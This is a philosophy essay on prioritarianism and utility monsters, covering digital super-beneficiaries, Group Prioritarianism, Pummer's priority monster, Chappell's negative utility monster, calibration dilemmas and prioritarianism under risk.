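Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that a being could have the monster's claim on resources without such a life. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe nine ways in which digital minds might become one. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.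 They might be capable of more intense pleasure, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. They might also be cheap to copy and keep running.

Digital minds that need few resources are especially awkward for prioritarians. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, the minds have a strong claim to it even if none of them is better off than a human being. Prioritarians then can't discount benefits to the minds on the ground that they are very well off. If the minds have short lives, their lifetime well-being may be low, in which case prioritarians give extra weight to benefiting them.

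The philosopher Frank Hong (2024) turns this into an argument about replacement. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. If the human is at 100, the human's value under the square root is 10 and the ten super-beneficiaries' combined value is 1,000. Under w/(w + 100), the figures are 0.5 and 9.9. Even if well-being above the best human level added no value, the ten would be worth ten times as much as one human at that level. Each such replacement therefore makes the world better, and if "better than" is transitive, a world without humans is best.

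Inequality also gives no reason to stop partway through the replacement. Once the last human has gone, everyone is equally well off, at a much higher level than before. Some prioritarians follow Parfit in applying their view only when the same people exist in both outcomes. They are not committed to replacement, but their theory gives them no reason to oppose it.

### Priority to groups

Hong's solution, Group Prioritarianism, applies the concave function to each group's total well-being rather than to each individual's. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would give a hundred polar bears 5 units of well-being each per year, while a shopping mall built on their habitat would give a thousand people 1 unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, but many people would still prefer the reserve, and Hong suggests that this is because the bears as a group have so little.

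If the two groups are humans and super-beneficiaries, the value of an outcome is g(humans' total) + g(super-beneficiaries' total). Hong supposes that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources as humans do. If g is the square root, the best division gives them 99.9 per cent of the resources and humanity 0.1 per cent. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, the shares are 99.99 and 0.01 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the same split as a compromise, because it gives a utilitarian almost everything and could still leave humans extremely rich.

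Under the logarithm, each group gets half. Multiplying a group's well-being by 1,000 only adds a constant to its logarithm, so efficiency has no effect on the best division. With −1/w, which is more concave, humans get about 97 per cent. The theory rejects complete replacement in all three cases, but humanity's share ranges from almost nothing to almost everything depending on the function, and Hong leaves that choice open.

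It also depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it ranks outcomes as utilitarianism does. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help to explain large differences in well-being, but says we have to identify them partly by asking which redistributions seem right. A critic can object that the theory then cannot support the judgement that humans deserve a share, because that judgement helped to pick out the groups.

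Another problem is that splitting a group can raise the combined value even when the total falls. If a group's value is the square root of its total, a group with a total of 1,000 has a value of 31.6. If it divides into two groups and one oppresses the other, leaving totals of 500 and 490, the combined value is 44.5. To avoid calling this an improvement, Hong holds that outcomes containing different groups cannot be compared. But this means that creating a new group through oppression does not make the world worse, and that a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one that also contains super-beneficiaries.

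Hong himself raises a further difficulty. In his example, a small group of royalty live splendidly, while an enormous population have lives barely worth living. A resource could be used either to double the well-being of everyone in the large group or to create one more royal, whose life would be just all right. Suppose the royals' total well-being is 10,000, the large group's is a trillion, and the new royal's would be 50. Under −1/w, creating the new royal adds about a million times as much value as helping the large group. Under the square root or the logarithm, helping the large group adds more value, so the problem arises here only if g is more sharply concave than these functions.

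Group Prioritarianism also faces a version of the Egyptology objection, because a group's total includes the lives of its past members. How well the ancient Egyptians lived could affect whether a chocolate bar does more good for an Egyptian or for someone else. Hong welcomes this implication because he thinks a group that suffered in the past may have a claim to reparations even after its living members have caught up.

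### Dividing a stock of resources

Group weights affect a lone monster differently from a crowd. Suppose a monster shares a stock of resources with n people and gets k times as much well-being from each unit as they do. If g is the square root and is applied to each person's well-being, then under the best division an extra unit of resources would add the same value whoever received it. The monster then gets k times as much of the stock as each other person, or k/(k + n) of the total, whereas a utilitarian would give it everything.

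The table compares this with the other views when k is 1,000 and there are a million people. It shows the share that goes to a single monster and the share that goes to ten million super-beneficiaries of the same kind. The rank weights again fall by 1 at each step, to 1 for the best off.

| How the weights work | One monster | Ten million super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, square root | 0.1% | 99.99% |
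| Individuals, logarithm | 0.0001% | 91% |
| Rank weights | 0.0000001% | 100% |
| Groups, square root | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Groups, logarithm | 50% | 50% |

When weights apply to individuals, humans get almost all of the resources if there is one monster, but very little if there are ten million. With group weights, humanity's share stays the same however many monsters there are. But if a lone monster counts as a group of its own, it gets at least half of the resources, far more than under ordinary prioritarianism.

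Under rank weights, the allocation changes most abruptly as the number of super-beneficiaries grows. A single monster gets just enough to bring it level with everyone else, because if it rose above them, their average weight would be about 500,000 times its own, far more than its advantage in efficiency. With ten million super-beneficiaries at the top, the million people's average weight is only about twice that of the super-beneficiaries. The people get nothing, because this is far too little to offset a thousandfold difference in efficiency.

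## What extra weight for the worse off costs

A weighting function that discounts the gains of someone far above everyone else also magnifies the gains of someone far below. Under −1/w, the function that favoured the city in Nagel's case, raising one person from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 500 to the value of the outcome. Raising 500 people from 1 to any higher level adds less than 500.

Other functions work better near zero, but well-being can also be negative, as in a life full of suffering. The formula w/(w + 100) is undefined at −100, so anyone who uses it needs another formula for very bad lives and has to decide how far the weight should keep rising as those lives get worse.

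### The priority monster

The philosopher Theron Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, argues that prioritarians have no good way to decide this. Pummer imagines a "priority monster", someone so badly off that extra weight for the worse off seems to give their smallest benefit precedence over everything else. Suppose a unit of well-being has a weight of 1 at zero, and the weight rises by 1 for every 100 units below zero. The weight is then 11 for someone in misery at −1,000 and 10,001 for a priority monster at −1,000,000. Giving the monster one unit adds about 10,001 to the weighted total, while raising the other person by 900 units adds only 5,850.

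Pummer uses a series of benefits to show that the problem does not depend on a badly chosen formula. The first is an enormous benefit for the worst-off person now alive. Each later benefit is slightly smaller than the one before and goes to someone much worse off, until a trivial benefit goes to the priority monster. If each benefit is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the trivial benefit is better than the enormous one.

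Pummer gives three reasons why prioritarians should accept every step:

- **Tradeoffs:** Prioritarians already hold that a smaller benefit to a worse-off person is sometimes better than a larger one to a better-off person, and they hold this because it seems right in particular cases.
- **Parity:** If the drop in benefit is small enough and the drop in well-being large enough, each step seems at least as plausible as those judgements.
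- **The Conditional:** Someone who accepts one claim because it is plausible should, other things being equal, accept another that is at least as plausible.

Pummer's example of Alfred and Abby supports Parity. Both are in intense pain every day, but Abby's life is much longer, which makes it much worse. We could spare Alfred 365 days of pain, or spare Abby six minutes less than that. Helping Abby seems better. It also seems better to spare Abby 29.9 minutes of a headache than to spare Alfred a 30-minute one. Utilitarians reject every step in the series, because each benefit is smaller than the last.

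### Ways out of the series

The series would stop if there were a worst possible life, because nobody could be much worse off than the person living it. Pummer finds it hard to believe that there is such a life, since another day of torment would make it worse. A prioritarian could instead set the weight by average well-being over a life, so that its length makes no difference. But torment can also become more intense, and this weighting would give priority to someone who suffers for one year over someone who suffers slightly less intensely for 10,000 years.

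Another option is to give no extra weight to trivial benefits. Suppose the smallest benefit that gets extra weight is relief from a week of intense pain. Pummer then imagines two priority monsters, one far worse off than the other. The same kind of series implies that this relief for the worse-off monster is better than any benefit, however large, for the other.

A limit on the weight blocks the conclusion. In one of Pummer's illustrations, the weight is 7 at −1, 7.5 at −2, 7.75 at −3, and so on towards 8. One unit of benefit to the priority monster can then never count for more than 8, so a large benefit to someone else in misery is better. Slowing the weight's rise is not enough, because it could still grow without limit.

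Pummer objects that a limit on the weights violates Parity. Someone at −4 has a weight of 7.875, so one unit for that person is better than 0.98 of a unit for anybody else, no matter how much worse off the other person is. Yet preferring the worse-off person here seems as plausible as the judgements that made prioritarianism attractive. A prioritarian can answer that if the conclusion is wrong, at least one of the steps leading to it must be wrong too. Pummer thinks the false conclusion then counts against all such judgements, including those prioritarians want to keep.

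A view can limit the weight at the bottom and also put a ceiling on value at the top. The function −ln(1 + e^(−w/100)), for example, does both, and so stops both monsters. But a limit on the weight lets priority fade away as people become worse off, which fits poorly with Stroppa's case for the ceiling. That case, like the Trade-off Condition, rests on the thought that priority should not fade away as people become better off.

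Arguments of this kind also pose a difficulty for utilitarians. Pummer constructs a similar series for Nozick's monster. At first everyone, including the monster, receives a very large benefit. At each step everyone else's benefit shrinks slightly and the monster's grows enormously, until only the monster receives anything. Utilitarians accept this conclusion. A prioritarian who accepts both limits avoids both conclusions, but has to reject a plausible step in each series.

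Pummer also has a version for egalitarians, who might otherwise say that helping the priority monster does little to reduce inequality across a large population. Maude is the only sentient being alive, and one other person will come into existence tomorrow on one of many remote islands. She must choose which island to send a care package to. On the first island, the person would be as badly off as the worst-off human today and would gain enormously from the package. On each later island, the person would be much worse off than on the one before and would gain slightly less. If the person is equally likely to appear on the first island or the last, Pummer argues, egalitarians will find it hard to avoid sending the package to the last, where it would do almost no good.

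This works against egalitarians who think a benefit matters more the further behind its recipient is, but not against those who give each rank a fixed weight. If Maude is better off than anyone who might appear, then whoever appears is the worse off of the two people on every island and gets the same weight, so the larger benefit is better.

Pummer concludes only that utilitarianism is more plausible than prioritarianism or egalitarianism in one respect, because it avoids the priority monster without giving up Parity or the Conditional. Pummer thinks one could defend the stronger claim that utilitarianism is more plausible overall, but does not explicitly argue for it.

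### A monster in agony

The priority monster gains almost nothing from being helped. Chappell describes a "negative utility monster" that also starts in immense suffering but gains a great deal from help. It cannot die and suffers at every moment. Any resource that could spare a human a week of mild suffering could spare the monster a year of agony. Utilitarians would give it an entire pile of unowned resources, and Chappell thinks this is very plausibly correct.

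Chappell then supposes that humanity has only a few years left and could end itself early to spare the being centuries of torture. Chappell finds the utilitarian verdict less obvious here but still defensible, and suggests that people may resist it because they unfairly favour whoever already has the resources.

If one being's interests can outweigh everyone else's in these cases, Nozick's case cannot be absurd for that reason alone. Chappell therefore attributes our resistance to it to either a failure of imagination or ordinary prioritarian intuition.

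Prioritarians can accept the second explanation and most of Chappell's verdicts. With a ceiling, they can still help the negative utility monster, because a concave function that keeps rising across all levels, including negative ones, can have a ceiling but not a floor. Relief from deep enough misery can therefore outweigh any given set of losses, while gains to someone whose life is already good cannot. Chappell finds the diagnosis reassuring for utilitarians because it reduces Nozick's objection to a familiar one. But the diagnosis also supports a ceiling, which explains why we might help the negative monster and refuse Nozick's.

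Someone who objects to letting one outweigh many can reply that the negative utility monster has a stronger claim than any other individual. A year of agony is worse than a week of mild suffering, so we can side with the monster without weighing its claim against the sum of everyone else's interests.

Chappell also considers a harder case for this kind of monster. The monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. There are ten resources to distribute, each worth 2 units to the monster or 1 to anyone else. Giving all ten to the monster brings everyone to −200, while giving one to each leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. The first division has the higher total, removes all inequality and is better for the worst off, so utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians should all favour it. Anyone who prefers the second must think that spreading benefits widely matters in itself.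 Chappell replies that identical treatment is fair only when people have identical interests, not when one has greater needs and gains more from help. That seems right in this case, where the monster is worse off and gains twice as much from each resource.

### Small inequalities and vast gains

Extreme consequences can also follow from modest judgements about ordinary people. In *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, Nebel and Stefánsson (2022) consider two people at the same level of well-being, w, and a change that would take 0.9 units from one and give 1 unit to the other. The change would raise total well-being by only 0.1 units, so it seems reasonable to prefer equality.

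But a prioritarian who rejects this change at every w must also reject a change in which everyone starts at w and half of them lose 8 units, however much the other half gains. This holds even if w is so high that people would still have excellent lives after the loss.

This is because the value of each further unit has to fall very quickly. Let the last unit below w have a value of 1. Rejecting the small change at every level means that each unit is worth less than 0.9 times the one before. The units above w are then worth less than 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which total less than 9 however many units are added. Counting down from w, the units below it are worth at least 1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on, so losing eight of them removes more than 11.9 in value.

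The result is less extreme if the prioritarian rejects the small change only at levels up to 100. With everyone at 75, they must then reject a change that takes 20 from each person in half the population and gives 902 to each person in the other half. If they would also reject taking only 0.75 from one person to give 1 to another, the gain they must refuse rises to about 1.67 million.

A ceiling does not by itself have these consequences. A prioritarian who uses w/(w + 100) avoids the extreme verdict by rejecting the modest one. If two people start at the same positive level, taking 0.9 from one to give 1 to the other is an improvement, and if both start at 100, a gain of 8.7 makes up for a loss of 8.

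Nebel and Stefánsson would consider that a last resort, but prioritarians can defend it. Two people who differ by a unit or two are almost equally well off, so prioritarians, who care about absolute levels, have little reason to weight their benefits very differently. If they take this option, though, they can no longer use our dislike of small inequalities as evidence for their view.

In *Should welfare equality be a global priority?* (2021), Stefánsson applies the problem to future generations. In the example, two generations of the same size are equally well off, and the earlier one could make an investment that would lower its own well-being by less than 10 per cent and give the later one the largest possible gain. Stefánsson expects most people to favour the investment, at least if the earlier generation is well off.

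Many prioritarians treat only ratios of well-being as meaningful, and their functions include the square root, the logarithm and −1/w. Stefánsson argues that if they favour the investment, and well-being is proportional to income, they cannot also prefer that two people have incomes of £20,000 each rather than £20,200 and £19,820. That preference would commit them to rejecting an 8 per cent loss for one generation, however much the other gained. None of these three functions ranks the equal incomes higher, and a function that does, such as −1/w¹¹, has to be far more concave.

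The investment can also count as an improvement under w/(w + 100). If both generations start at 100 and the earlier one gives up 10 units per person, the later one needs to gain only a little over 11 units per person.

Rank-weighted views face a different version of the dilemma. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, an egalitarian would not accept a loss of 0.9 units for one person in exchange for a gain of 1 unit for the next better off, wherever the two rank. Each person must then have less than 0.9 times the weight of the next worse off. Over thousands of ranks, the weights become so small that a loss of 2 units for the worse-off half of the population outweighs a gain of 10²²⁹ units for the better-off half.

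Weights that fall by 1 at each rank avoid this result, but they favour equality in such small trades only among the nine best-off people. Nebel and Stefánsson find it strange to care more about inequality among them than among people who are worse off.

According to Stefánsson, prioritarians and egalitarians can give the worse off almost no priority when little is at stake, accept extreme priority when a lot is at stake, or abandon their views. Utilitarians have a related problem when they use diminishing marginal utility to explain why unequal wealth is bad. If diminishing marginal utility explains a preference for two people having £100,000 each over one having £101,000 and the other £99,500, and the same pattern holds across a wide range of wealth, it also implies that £75,000 each is better than £17 trillion for one and £67,000 for the other.

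### A gamble for one person

Extra weight for bad outcomes can also conflict with a person's own interests when nobody else is affected. Suppose someone with a well-being of 100 could take a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of rising to M and a 60 per cent chance of falling to 10. Their expected well-being from the gamble is 0.4M + 6, which exceeds 100 once M passes 235 and grows without limit as M increases.

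The simplest way to apply prioritarianism to risk is to calculate the moral value of each possible outcome and average these values, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this ex post prioritarianism. Under the square root, the gamble is better than staying at 100 once M passes about 410, and under the logarithm once it passes about 3,160. Under w/(w + 100), the gamble is never better, because its value stays below 0.455 however large M is, while staying at 100 has a value of 0.5. Under that function, someone choosing on this person's behalf would have to refuse any chance of success up to 45 per cent, although there are no victims to protect.

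In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka objects to such verdicts with a one-child version of Nagel's case. A teenager has a 50 per cent chance of developing a severe disability, and his aunt must choose between moving the family to the city and moving it to the suburb before anyone knows whether he will develop it. The suburb would benefit him slightly more if he stays healthy than the city would if he becomes disabled. Otsuka argues that the aunt may choose the suburb, because it maximises the teenager's expected well-being and no one else's claim competes with his.

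Otsuka also measures well-being by ideally rational, self-interested preferences among gambles. On that measure, saying that M is enormous implies that a rational person would take the gamble to reach it.

Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve make a second objection. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, one treatment would raise a person with a severe impairment from 2 to 4, and another would raise a person with a slight impairment from 7 to 10. Under the square-root weighting, the first treatment is better both when two people have different impairments and when one person is equally likely to develop either. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that this ignores the difference between competing claims of different people and alternative futures for one person.

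Some prioritarians respond by giving extra weight to the worse off only when people's interests conflict. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, doubts that conflict makes such a difference. In one case, Tom and Ted will either both fare very badly or both fare very well. In another, one will fare badly and the other well. In each case, we could help whoever is badly off or give a slightly larger benefit to whoever is well off. If each person is equally likely to fare badly or well, the two cases look the same from each person's point of view, and Parfit thinks we should help the badly off in both.

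Other prioritarians deny that a gamble's value to a person equals its expected well-being. If that value depends on the same function g, morality and self-interest agree. But if g is w/(w + 100), self-interest would then also require the person to refuse a 40 per cent chance of any gain, however large.

Ex ante prioritarianism instead applies g to each person's expected well-being, so it recommends the gamble once M passes 235. But it can rank two options equally even when one is certain to turn out worse by prioritarian standards. Suppose two people can each have 50 for certain, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 80 and which gets 20. Each person's expected well-being is 50 either way, so the view ranks them equally, although every prioritarian considers 80 and 20 worse than 50 and 50.

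As Otsuka describes it, Parfit's proposed compromise gives priority weight both to people's prospects and to their eventual well-being. In Otsuka's one-child case, the compromise still favours the city, though less strongly.

Giving weight to prospects also weakens the protection against Nozick's monster. Suppose a million and one people each have welfare 100, and a fair lottery will turn one of them into the monster and reduce the rest to 10. Even if g has a ceiling, the lottery is an improvement under ex ante prioritarianism once the monster's welfare, M, exceeds about 90 million, which is also the utilitarian threshold. If a compromise view gives ex ante and ex post value equal weight and uses w/(w + 100) for both, the threshold is about 990 million. Ex post prioritarianism with the same ceiling rejects the lottery for every M, but it also rejects the gamble that would harm nobody else.
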